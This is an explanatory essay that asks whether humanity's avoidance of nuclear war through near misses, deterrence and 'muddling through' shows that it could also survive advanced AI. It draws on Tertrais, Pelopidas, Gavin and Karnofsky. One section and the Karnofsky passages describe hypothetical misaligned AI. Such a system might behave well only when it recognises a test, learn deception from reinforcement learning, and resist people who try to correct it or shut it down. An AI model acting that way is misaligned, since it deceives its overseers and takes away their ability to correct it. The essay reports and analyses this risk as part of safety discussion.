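# Nuclear near misses as a precedent for surviving advanced AI

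## The argument from nuclear survival and the background it needs

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them and several crises have brought nuclear-armed states close to fighting one another. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which states came near to nuclear use, with causes ranging from a faulty computer chip to a failed coup. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists sixty historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, including the one that did, in 1945. A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not.

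People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) draw opposite lessons from this record. Some take it as evidence that a civilization can live through a dangerous technology with ordinary institutions and moderate luck. Others think that humanity gambled and happened to win, and a third group doubts that the nuclear record has much to teach about AI at all. The hopeful reading, set out as an argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

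1. Humanity handled nuclear weapons badly by any ideal standard.
2. It avoided nuclear war all the same.
3. It did so through causes that people can rely on again.
4. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that matter.
5. So humanity may survive AI too, without exceptional wisdom.

Premise 1 is more important to the argument than it may seem. If governments had managed nuclear weapons superbly, the record would show only that superb management works, and few people expect superb management of AI. But premise 1 also makes premise 3 harder to defend. The more reckless the conduct was, the less obvious it is what reliable cause could have kept the weapons from being used.

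Supporters of the muddling-through view accept all four premises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has defended a version of it. Supporters of the luck view accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. They think the weapons stayed unused partly because the right person happened to be on duty, or a fault happened to show up in a quiet week, and that nobody can count on such luck again. Sceptics about the analogy dispute premise 4. They can stay neutral on why humanity survived the Cold War, since whatever prevented nuclear war may be absent in the case of AI.

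Premise 1 has its doubters too, mostly among the optimists. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the user Buck reconstructs his conversations with them. His opponent distrusts stories of recklessness and prefers questions on which people could have placed clear bets in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in anger over the next fifty years. The answer was zero, and Buck concedes that he would have lost that bet. He replies that he would have won nearly all the bets about conduct, such as whether some government would build a doomsday machine. An optimist who wins this exchange ends up arguing that humanity handles dangerous technology well, which is a different argument from the numbered one and a bolder claim than the case for muddling through needs.

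### Deterrence and the minutes for a decision

The usual explanation of why nobody fired is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Lewis and colleagues summarise and question this account, in which fear of massive retaliation and a shared understanding of how nuclear states behave kept the weapons unused.

Deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. If state A could destroy all of state B's weapons in a surprise strike, A would have little to fear from striking, and B, knowing this, would feel pressure in a crisis to fire its weapons before it lost them. A second-strike force, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike, eases both problems. The standard example is the missile submarine, which hides at sea. When both sides have such a force, neither can expect to escape retaliation by striking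 first.

Land-based missiles are a weaker foundation, because they sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows. In the 1970s American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy their Minuteman missiles and command posts. According to contributors to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, the planners responded with a plan to fire the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived. The United States adopted this posture in 1979 under the name "launch under attack", though "launch on warning" is the plainer term. As the Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament association, defines it, the leader must decide quickly enough after sensors report incoming missiles for the retaliatory missiles to leave before any warhead has landed. The group notes that many people take "launch under attack" to mean a launch after the first detonations, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it in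 the late 1970s as a launch that follows warning alone.

A missile from Russia reaches the United States in thirty minutes or less, according to The Japan Times (2017). In that time, crews in the early-warning centres must establish that the signal is real and pass it up the chain, and commanders must lay out the options for the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, says the launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves eighteen to twenty-eight minutes for everything else, of which the president has at most twelve. Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former launch officer, told The Japan Times that the president has ten at most. The briefing beforehand may last less than a minute, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a guide to the American procedure. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin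 Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that no second person has to approve the order, and that nobody can call it back if the alarm turns out to be false.

American officials saw this difficulty as early as the Carter administration. In a declassified critique released by the National Security Archive (2019), they accepted that a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes but argued that policy should not require him to. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that under time pressure the president might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false warning. The analyst proposes that the president "decide under attack", which means giving him the means to order a delayed response. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that quick launch of land-based missiles is no longer necessary for deterrence because most American warheads are on submarines.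 The United States nevertheless kept its quick-launch posture after the Cold War.

Defenders of high alert are probably right that it makes an enemy less likely to attack, as Baum and colleagues observe, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. The safer alert level depends on the relative size of those two risks, and nobody has measured either well.

### Accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation

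There are several ways nuclear weapons could go off without anyone wanting a nuclear war, and a safeguard against one may not help against another.

An accidental detonation is an explosion that nobody authorised, for example after a bomber crashes with its bombs aboard. The main barriers are mechanical and electrical safeguards inside the weapon. Such an explosion could kill a great many people, but Baum and colleagues define nuclear war as an attack with nuclear weapons by one state on another, so they count an accident only if it sets off such a war. Lewis and colleagues also leave weapons accidents out of their thirteen cases.

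A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. The weapons and the chain of command may work exactly as designed, but the information is wrong. A satellite may register a natural event as an attack, or data from a training exercise may enter a live warning system, as happened in the United States in 1979. A leader could then start a war by ordering what he believes is retaliation. Launch on warning, the policy of firing before any warheads land, makes this danger much worse, because a leader who could wait half an hour would learn that the alarm was false when no warheads landed.

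Inadvertent escalation is a slide into war that no leader chose, caused by accident, misreading or loss of control over subordinates. It is most likely during a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side expects the worst of the other. Baum and colleagues describe each state as having an inclination to use its nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross before the state uses them. Tension with a rival raises the inclination, while a strong international norm against nuclear use keeps the threshold high. A false alarm that officers would dismiss on a quiet day could push a state over its threshold during a crisis. An accidental detonation could have the same effect if someone mistook it for the start of an attack.

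### Muddling through

States never agreed on an overall plan for these dangers. They built the weapons first and added hotlines, locks and treaties piecemeal, often after a scare. The name for this approach comes from Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist at Yale University.

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. The textbook method would have the official rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets, and work out which policy best achieves those values. Lindblom held that people can do this only for very simple problems. Administrators facing a complex problem choose a fairly simple goal, such as level prices, allow a few other goals to complicate it and disregard most of the rest.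 His formal name for this practice was "successive limited comparisons".

Two years later, Lindblom (1961) described the method in more detail in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. Policymakers consider only options that differ a little from present policy, and they treat each choice as one in a series. They need not agree on ultimate aims, since people with quite different aims can support the same sales tax. Nor does anyone have to consider every value at stake, because other people eventually attend to the values that one group neglects, without central coordination. In Lindblom's example, the planners of a highway programme think only about defence, congestion and economic development. When the plan reaches Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities argue for interests that the planners ignored. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people go driving on Sundays,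 and only then do they look for a remedy.

Highway planning leaves time for this, and nobody's survival depends on the churchmen noticing early. *Incrementalism and Implementation*, university lecture notes on Lindblom, credits the method with avoiding serious, lasting mistakes because people can test their predictions as they go and adjust. That benefit requires each step to be small and someone to be able to take the next step after a wrong one, and an order to launch several hundred missiles meets neither condition.

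Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom, found the same limit with civilian technologies such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power. In *Averting Catastrophe*, they argued that trial and error is a poor strategy when one error can harm millions of people, when the damage is irreversible or when the evidence arrives late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took some twenty-five years to accumulate. Yet they also found that the United States had so far escaped catastrophe from these technologies, and they leaned towards crediting a system, though an incomplete one, rather than luck. Regulators had required protections to limit the damage from failures, had at times assumed the worst where they were uncertain, and had tested for hazards in advance.

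Morone and Woodhouse did not study nuclear weapons, but a defender of muddling through could use their finding to answer the objection about fatal errors. The method can work for a dangerous technology if most errors stop short of catastrophe and people can still learn from them. On this view, near misses are the errors that governments learn from, provided that someone notices them and fixes the problems they reveal.

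### Measuring a near miss by its barriers

How reassuring a near miss is depends on what stopped it from becoming a catastrophe. A barrier is anything that could do this, such as a technical safeguard, a second sensor, a procedure or a person's judgement. The fewer independent barriers remained, the closer the incident came to catastrophe.

In an invented example, a warning system has three barriers between a false alarm and war: a second sensor that can contradict the first, a duty officer who can judge the alarm false, and a president who can decline to fire. Each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, so one false alarm in a thousand leads to war (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If the second sensor shows that an alarm is false, two barriers remain, and the chance that both would have failed is one in a hundred. If the alarm gets past the sensor and the officer, only the president remains,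 and the chance of war is one in ten.

The assumption of independence carries most of the weight in this sum. Suppose that each barrier still fails one time in ten, but that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause which disables all three at once. The shared cause then strikes in one incident out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine the barriers fail separately, each with a chance of one in eleven. The chance of war per incident becomes

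0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about eleven incidents in a thousand instead of one. No single barrier has become less reliable, and an inspector who tested them one by one would find nothing amiss.

Shared causes of this kind are easy to imagine in a nuclear command. A second officer adds little protection if both officers are looking at the same faulty screen. A severe crisis makes everyone more likely to believe the alarm, and launch on warning subjects every check to the same deadline.

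Counting the barriers in a real incident is harder, because it means judging what people would have done if events had gone a little further. Baum and colleagues declined to rate their sixty incidents for closeness, noting that experts disagree. Lewis and colleagues hold that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, whereas Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Human judgement is the most contentious barrier. Lewis and colleagues conclude that on several occasions individuals prevented nuclear use by their own decisions, often in breach of protocol. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about whether other officers in their place would have done the same. A defender of the premise can answer that they probably would have, because armed forces select level-headed officers. On the luck view, they might well have followed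 the rules instead.

### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

The parties to this argument worry most about an AI takeover, a permanent loss of human control to misaligned AI systems, which could happen without anyone using AI as a weapon. Misaligned AI systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Lindblom's method cannot repair a permanent loss of control, so anyone who hopes to muddle through has to count on smaller failures coming first. Concern centres on AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

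The concern starts with how developers train AI systems. They reinforce behaviour that scores well rather than specifying a system's aims directly, and a system can score well without acquiring the aim they intended. Good behaviour in tests does not rule this out, because a system able to recognise a test might behave differently outside it. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable misaligned system might work against people who tried to correct it or switch it off. Critics question individual steps in this argument, for example whether AI systems will have stable aims at all, or whether developers would hand over much power before noticing that something was wrong.

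In *How good is humanity at coordination?* Buck reported that the optimists he argued with tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) at 1 to 10 per cent, and that people in his own camp put it at 40 to 80 per cent. These were informal guesses from a small community in 2020, but even a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe is serious. The optimists also tended to think nuclear history showed that humanity was good at handling dangerous technology, while Buck's camp tended to see the same history as a mess.

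## The case that ordinary caution and institutions were enough

The hopeful argument depends on premise 3, the claim that humanity avoided nuclear war through causes it can rely on again. The most direct defender of that premise among nuclear specialists is Tertrais, deputy director of the think tank Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, Tertrais (2017) rejects the common claim that errors, false alarms and deliberate decisions have repeatedly brought the world to the edge of nuclear catastrophe, and that luck saved it.

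### Tertrais's review of the alleged close calls

Tertrais examined 37 known episodes since 1945 that were reputed to be close calls. Twelve were technical incidents and 25 were alleged nuclear crises. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He graded the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

His standard for what counts as a close call is clearer in a later book, which Nonfiction.fr's *The Past and Future of Nuclear Deterrence* reviews. There he used the testimony of former officials to list eighteen moments when a state might have used nuclear weapons. He doubts that any of them brought the world to the brink of nuclear war, because the politicians and officers involved either never considered firing or consciously decided against it.

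Baum and colleagues drew on Tertrais's article for their list of incidents, and several of their entries show that an alarming story can prove less serious when someone checks it. In 1952 President Truman claimed to have driven Soviet troops out of Iran six years earlier with an ultimatum that involved a nuclear threat, but researchers found only a diplomatic note calling on the Soviets to leave. Reports that a Soviet submarine took nuclear weapons into the Bay of Bengal during the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971 seem to come from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine", which refers to the boat's engine. In 1968 American commanders in Vietnam studied using tactical nuclear weapons to defend their base at Khe Sanh, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson that it was inconceivable that anyone would recommend using them.

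Other entries on the same list are harder to dismiss. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, American officials drew up a detailed plan to attack 1,077 targets and destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. President Kennedy considered a first strike, but instead had a deputy give a speech about the size of the American arsenal. Tertrais can count this as prudence, since Kennedy chose the milder option. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 fits his thesis less well. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended using nuclear weapons if the Chinese attack intensified, and the United States made plans to do so. The danger passed when China's leaders abruptly agreed to negotiate, before American restraint was tested. Baum and colleagues consider it unclear what the United States would have done if the fighting had continued.

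Tertrais's standard concerns what leaders wanted, so it is a good measure of how close they came to starting a nuclear war on purpose, but a poorer measure of the danger from false alarms, which could lead to a war nobody intended. Under this standard, a conscious refusal also counts as reassuring, even though it may mean that every safeguard except one person's judgement had already failed. According to Nonfiction.fr, Tertrais himself accepts that a war between the two Cold War blocs would probably have escalated quickly.

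The other difficulty is selection, because Tertrais could only examine episodes that people outside government had heard of. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that classified data will keep any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so even a better list could establish only a lower bound on the risk. Baum and colleagues suspect that their own list has too many American cases, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it well. Tertrais may be right that alarmed writers padded the public list, and removing the weak cases is useful, but it doesn't show how many serious incidents are still in Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani files.

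### Why leaders were prudent

Even if Tertrais is right that leaders were prudent, it matters why, because some causes of prudence are more dependable than others. Scholars have proposed several causes.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited fear of retaliation for the absence of nuclear war. He argued that hardly any political goal is worth such a war, so states that press their claims back off long before anyone fires. He thought this made the probability of nuclear war close to zero. His long-standing opponent Scott Sagan disputed that conclusion by pointing to accidents and false alarms. If Waltz is right, it should matter little which government has the bomb, since every government faces the same threat. Waltz even argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would make the Middle East more stable.

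The historian Francis Gavin's best example is probably Mao's China. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he recalls that China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and threatened Taiwan, and that Mao spoke of prevailing in a nuclear war. After it acquired the bomb, China built few weapons, remained deterred and soon became a de facto American ally. Tertrais adds that nuclear-armed states have often invaded states without nuclear weapons, such as Hungary, Iraq and Ukraine, but have rarely been invaded themselves. He argues that the exceptions were limited in scope, since Egypt wanted only to retake the Sinai in 1973 and Argentina attacked islands far from Britain in 1982. The pattern is suggestive, but most nuclear-armed states also have strong conventional forces, which would discourage invaders anyway.

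Waltz's theory is worse at explaining how nuclear rivals treat each other. Once both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither should gain much from more or better weapons. Yet the United States kept planning to destroy Soviet weapons before their launch and also pursued missile defence. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, discusses four books published since 2020, including one by Gavin, all of which start from this puzzle. A defender of Waltz can reply that fear was strong enough to prevent nuclear war but too weak to prevent an arms race. That may be so, but it is hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of war, because governments that spend heavily on preparing to fight a nuclear war presumably think they might have to.

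John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in the 1980s that the bomb had little to do with the long peace. The great powers had just been through two ruinous wars, the victors of 1945 were fairly content with what they held, and the prospect of a third world war with tanks and ordinary bombs was enough to deter them. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. The first is worse, but people who want to live avoid both. Gavin similarly argues that, in a world without nuclear weapons, a Soviet Union devastated by war and a United States with no interest in new territory need not have fought each other. He adds that conquest has since become less attractive for reasons that have little to do with deterrence, such as trade, higher farm yields and the cost of occupying a hostile population.

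If Mueller is right, developed states should avoid major wars whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Tertrais rejects this, arguing that war-weariness did not stop nuclear-armed states from fighting in Korea, Vietnam and their colonies, and that the United States and the Soviet Union did not depend on each other economically. Mueller could answer that these wars were small compared with the one everybody feared. But Korea is an awkward case for him because American and Chinese armies fought each other there.

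In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald emphasised a norm against using nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, summarises her idea as saying that nuclear use has come to seem off-limits, and that a state that broke the taboo would face consequences beyond the damage done by the weapons. A taboo can explain why states have held back against enemies that could not retaliate, which fear of retaliation cannot easily explain. Tertrais gives the example of Korea, where American leaders held back partly because they did not want to be the ones to drop the bomb again, especially in Asia.

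The taboo against using nuclear weapons was not yet strong in the 1950s. During the Taiwan Strait crisis, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why smaller nuclear weapons "shouldn't be used just exactly as you would use a bullet". Deterrence was also fairly weak, because the Soviet Union was much less able to strike American cities than it later became. Scholars cite these two restraints most often, yet no country used nuclear weapons that decade even though both were weak.

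Leaders may have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because the weapons are seldom much use. When McNamara ruled them out at Khe Sanh, he cited the terrain and other local conditions to Johnson, and mentioned neither morality nor retaliation. In *Politically unthinkable*, Michaels complains that scenarios of nuclear war dwell on what states could do with the weapons and avoid the question of what political purpose this would serve. If using them would rarely serve one well, leaders need less self-control than the scenarios imply.

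These causes work better against deliberate attack than against false alarms. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, argues that deterrence, diplomacy and arms control do not explain why officers faced with false alarms declined to assume the worst, and credits a sense of common humanity instead. This explanation is appealing, but nuclear forces were not designed to rely on officers' sense of common humanity.

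### Exaggerated alarm

Gavin's own contribution is more a warning about forecasts than a theory of why leaders held back. He writes that as early as 1947, observers considered a nuclear third world war all but inevitable. Later they expected dozens of less responsible states to get the bomb, and after that some leading experts thought terrorists were nearly certain to set one off on American soil. None of this happened. George Perkovich gives a more recent example in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), where he disputes a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024.

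A long series of failed predictions is a reason to be sceptical of the next one. Gavin thinks that people have exaggerated the nuclear dangers of the period since the Cold War, but he says declassified documents show that the crises of the Cold War itself were often "far more unstable and dangerous than we had thought". He also denies that anyone really knows why a thermonuclear war never came. His evidence therefore counts equally against confident predictions of doom and confidence in premise 3.

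### Why the explanations do not add up

Waltz, Mueller and Tannenwald agree that luck was not the main reason nuclear war was avoided, but they agree on very little else. Mueller holds that the great powers would have kept the peace without the bomb. If he is right, their peace is no evidence that the bomb keeps it, and Waltz loses the main support for his argument. All three are explaining the same eighty years, so the more one explanation accounts for, the less is left for the others or for luck.

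Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives fear of retaliation a 60 per cent chance of being the main reason for survival and luck 40 per cent. After reading Mueller, she gives his explanation 25 per cent. If she takes that share from the other two in proportion, fear of retaliation falls to 45 per cent and luck to 30. Her confidence that survival had a dependable cause, whether fear of retaliation or the one Mueller proposes, rises from 60 to 70 per cent, not to the 85 she would get by adding his 25 to the original 60.

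Some of the causes can operate together. Biggs (2024) treats mutually assured destruction and the taboo as complementary, since both make nuclear weapons less attractive to use. On that reading, fear restrained states when they faced a nuclear-armed enemy, and the taboo restrained them otherwise. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that many of the cases involved only one restraint.

### What institutions achieved

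Nuclear proliferation gives the optimists better evidence about institutions than the absence of war does, because historians can use archives to trace what officials decided and what resulted. Gavin reconstructed one such decision. Before China tested its first atomic device in October 1964, most American policymakers regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little to stop it. Some, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, therefore suggested giving the weapons to friendly countries such as India and Japan.

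President Johnson then asked Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's former deputy, to lead a committee on the problem. The committee considered options ranging from preventive attacks to helping many states build the bomb. It recommended making non-proliferation a much higher priority and using every means short of preventive action. Johnson personally intervened to change the policy, which laid the groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The wave of new nuclear states that people feared in the 1960s did not occur.

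This was successful muddling through, in which a government reacted late to an event it had failed to prevent, and an ordinary committee found a policy that worked tolerably well for decades. Gavin's explanation of its success is less flattering. He argues that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons largely because even a weak state with a bomb could deter it from acting as it wished. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep the bomb from West Germany and China, so the two rivals worked together. Both were far less restrained about their own arsenals. The episode suggests that institutions can control a dangerous technology without much wisdom when the strongest powers want to keep it from others, but it offers less hope when those powers would have to restrain themselves.

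### Karnofsky's argument about AI

Holden Karnofsky applied a similar outlook to AI in a 2023 essay on what he called "success without dignity". He imagined a future in which the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no surprising insights. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent. He did not claim that people would be fine, and he warned readers against relaxing. Since he thought events could go many different ways, he expected more work to be especially valuable.

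Most of the essay describes how such a success might come about. Developers would first have to build AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and safe, which Karnofsky thought might be easy or fiendishly hard. Fairly simple measures could help, such as training some systems to argue that others are dangerous, with people checking a sample of the arguments, or searching hard for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. If this worked, safe systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People could then use the safe systems to find a general method of alignment, demonstrate the danger in a way that persuades governments to act, or fix enough security holes that even very capable systems stay contained.

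One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened since 2023, when the most capable models had gone through only a little reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards results and can therefore reward deception. He guessed that the situation would change for the worse, and developers now rely on such training far more.

He also considered three objections: that AI systems may quickly become far more powerful than the people supervising them, that highly capable systems may develop ambitious aims of their own, and that a few misaligned systems could do fatal damage even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50 per cent likely to be right, which still allows a high chance that at least one is. If each had a 45 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.55³, or about 17 per cent. His figure of more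 than 10 per cent is modest, and many people who are very worried about AI could accept it.

Karnofsky turned to nuclear history near the end of the essay, in a part he called hand-wavy. He wrote that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close. His examples are organisations he helped build, the eradication of smallpox, recent progress in solar power, and whatever has prevented nuclear detonations, other than tests, since 1945. He expected society's handling of AI to look just as bad, with flawed safety methods, rules that companies can get around, and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. He argued that none of this has to end in catastrophe, just as a bednet with large holes may still keep someone from getting malaria.

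The comparison accurately describes how nuclear policy looked from the inside. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration announced a strategy of "flexible response", meant to replace a single all-out nuclear strike with a range of options. Gavin found that NATO's supreme commander in Europe later banned the phrase from his headquarters because so many of his staff did not know what it meant. When James Schlesinger, defence secretary under President Nixon, examined the war plans, he was stunned to find the same rigid, massive strike that everyone thought Kennedy had discarded.

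Karnofsky's "whatever" did not commit him to deterrence, the taboo or any other cause, and he thought that good luck might be enough for AI too. His argument therefore assumes less about nuclear history than premise 3 does. He needed an example of something that looked terrible and turned out well, and an outcome due largely to chance would still be an example.

### From "it looked terrible and worked" to "it may work"

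Ventures that failed also looked terrible from up close, with much the same disorder that Karnofsky saw in organisations that did well. Space shuttle flights before the 1986 Challenger disaster had come back with damaged booster seals, and managers took the safe returns as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

An example with invented numbers shows how much Karnofsky's observation can change what someone should infer from chaos. Suppose that 95 per cent of ventures that fail look terrible along the way, and that someone initially gives a particular venture an even chance of success. If she believes that only 20 per cent of successful ventures look terrible along the way, seeing chaos should lower her estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If Karnofsky persuades her that the figure is 80 per cent, the same chaos should lower her estimate only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about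 46 per cent.

That is a useful reply to anyone who infers doom from the mess alone, but it only returns her estimate to roughly where it started. If she had started at 10 per cent, the same reasoning would have left her at about 9. As long as failures look terrible at least as often as successes do, no number of untidy successes can raise the estimate above its starting point, which has to be justified some other way.

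Karnofsky starts from the claim that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof lies with those who think it nearly certain. This is a fair argument against near-certainty, but it is little help in choosing a probability between 10 and 90 per cent. The good outcome can also be described as specific, since it requires people in every country to keep control of increasingly capable systems for as long as such systems exist. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how hard alignment is and how much warning people will get, and nuclear history has no bearing on how hard alignment is.

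The nuclear case also differs from his other examples. Health workers fighting smallpox could fail in one district and try again, and they could watch cases fall until none remained. Preventing nuclear use is never finished in that way. A government can see that a year passed without a launch, but it cannot tell from that whether its precautions worked or were never tested.

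## The case that survival depended on luck

Several people who helped run American nuclear policy came to think that luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war, and some scholars now argue the same. If they are right, premise 3 is false.

### What the participants said

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He attributed the crisis's peaceful end to "plain dumb luck" in a February 1969 Esquire article replying to Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

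Acheson had a motive for calling the outcome luck, because if the naval blockade succeeded through skill, his own advice had been wrong. According to Time's *Bobby's View*, he had supported the Joint Chiefs of Staff in calling for an invasion, but the president chose the blockade instead. He later complained, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the administration had been "too eager to liquidate this thing" and should have kept increasing the pressure on Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Life magazine quoted him calling Kennedy "not decisive", according to the newspaper report *Kennedy was out of his depth*. He also meant luck in a fairly narrow sense, that Kennedy was lucky to face an opponent who lost his nerve.

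Robert McNamara, who helped to manage the crisis as defence secretary, is a weightier witness because he changed his mind even though it hurt his reputation somewhat. *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an anniversary essay for Time by Rusk, McNamara and colleagues, called the outcome fundamentally the achievement of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Even then, they thought the gravest risk had been that events would carry the conflict beyond both men's control. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) notes that McNamara argued against the role of luck until later in life. In the 2003 documentary The Fog of War, he said that luck had prevented nuclear war. By then he knew that Kennedy's advisers had misjudged the danger. *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (Weiner) points out that they threatened the Soviet leadership without understanding that the nuclear weapons in Cuba were already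 functional.

General Lee Butler was the last head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. After retiring, he campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He said that the world had escaped the Cold War without a nuclear holocaust through some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention, and that he suspected divine intervention had contributed most. Weiner also quotes him calling deterrence a "false god". Butler knew the war plans and the forces better than almost anyone, but he made his remark about the Cold War in support of abolition, and it was about the whole system rather than any particular incident.

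Tertrais also drew on former officials' testimony but reached the opposite conclusion. Officials can say how much control they felt they had, but not what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently.

### Pelopidas on luck and overconfidence

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has done more than anyone to turn such remarks into a scholarly argument. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) defines nuclear luck, roughly, as avoiding an unwanted nuclear explosion for reasons independent of people's methods of control, or because those methods failed. For example, control fails when an officer ignores an order to report every alarm, but if the alarm he doesn't report is false, his disobedience may prevent a war.

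Kalanyos similarly places luck in the gaps in risk management, where an incident gets past the precautions and something outside them stops it from escalating. Kalanyos also criticises the writer Alan Phillips for trying to calculate the probability of survival, arguing that luck is by nature unpredictable. That seems too strong, since a roulette player has no control over the result but still knows the odds. A good outcome can also be very likely even when nobody controls it. Pelopidas's definition helps in deciding whether control produced an outcome, but knowing what to expect next time also requires some idea of the odds.

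Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that governments underrate luck because failures to learn from past crises have left officials and scholars overconfident that they can manage the next one. He studied how the French experienced and later interpreted the Cuban missile crisis, because he thinks France shows some sources of this overconfidence in an acute form. He also thinks that scholars have often misunderstood nuclear crises by extrapolating from theory instead of reading the documents. He disputes the assumption that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically frightens leaders into caution, which challenges Waltz's argument that leaders are careful because they are afraid. Leaders who go through a crisis without much fear may not be careful.

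In his later article, he also criticizes scholarship on the nuclear age. Everyone who writes about the period is a survivor, so they naturally start from the happy ending and look for its causes, and any precaution that was in place then looks like one of them. If war had come, the remaining historians would probably have explained why the same precautions were bound to fail. This is a fair warning about method, but it does not show that control was weak, because historians with this habit would overrate control even if it had been excellent.

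Weiner also draws on deterrence theory. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, neither could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader lets a crisis become so dangerous that war might begin without anyone choosing it, and the opponent backs down to escape the danger. If deterrence worked this way, it depended partly on luck. A threat that carries a one in twenty chance of war will usually end peacefully, and each time it does, it will look like skilful deterrence. Weiner concludes that if people's survival depends on such a gamble, they should at least have a say in whether to take it.

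### The Chatham House cases

Pelopidas also wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, the Chatham House study of thirteen near misses, with Lewis and other colleagues. The study covers incidents in which states considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. Four of the thirteen date from October and November 1962. Four others began with false warnings, caused by an exercise tape, a computer chip, a fault in a Soviet warning system and a research rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a missile. The rest include the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and two confrontations between India and Pakistan.

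The researchers used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to reconstruct what led towards nuclear use in each case and what prevented it. They looked for several sources for each claim but admit that secrecy left many cases poorly documented.

Most of the cases happened when political tension was already high, and in many of them a little extra time let someone correct a mistake. Leaders and hotlines helped less than people assume. During the American false alarm of 1979 and the Soviet one of 1983, neither country's leader knew what was happening. American officials could not get through to China on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision in 2001. India and Pakistan relied on outside mediators.

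The study's best support for the luck view, its finding about individual judgement, comes partly from how the researchers chose their cases. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they wanted to study human judgement and thought deliberate hedging, rather than misperception, had driven the crisis. A sample chosen this way will contain many people whose judgement mattered, so it cannot show how often individuals, rather than equipment or procedures, stop an incident. Lewis and colleagues also claim to know "with certainty" that nuclear use was more probable than expected, which is more than thirteen cases without a probability estimate can establish. The study does support a more modest claim, that on some occasions following the rules would have been dangerous and a person chose not to follow them.

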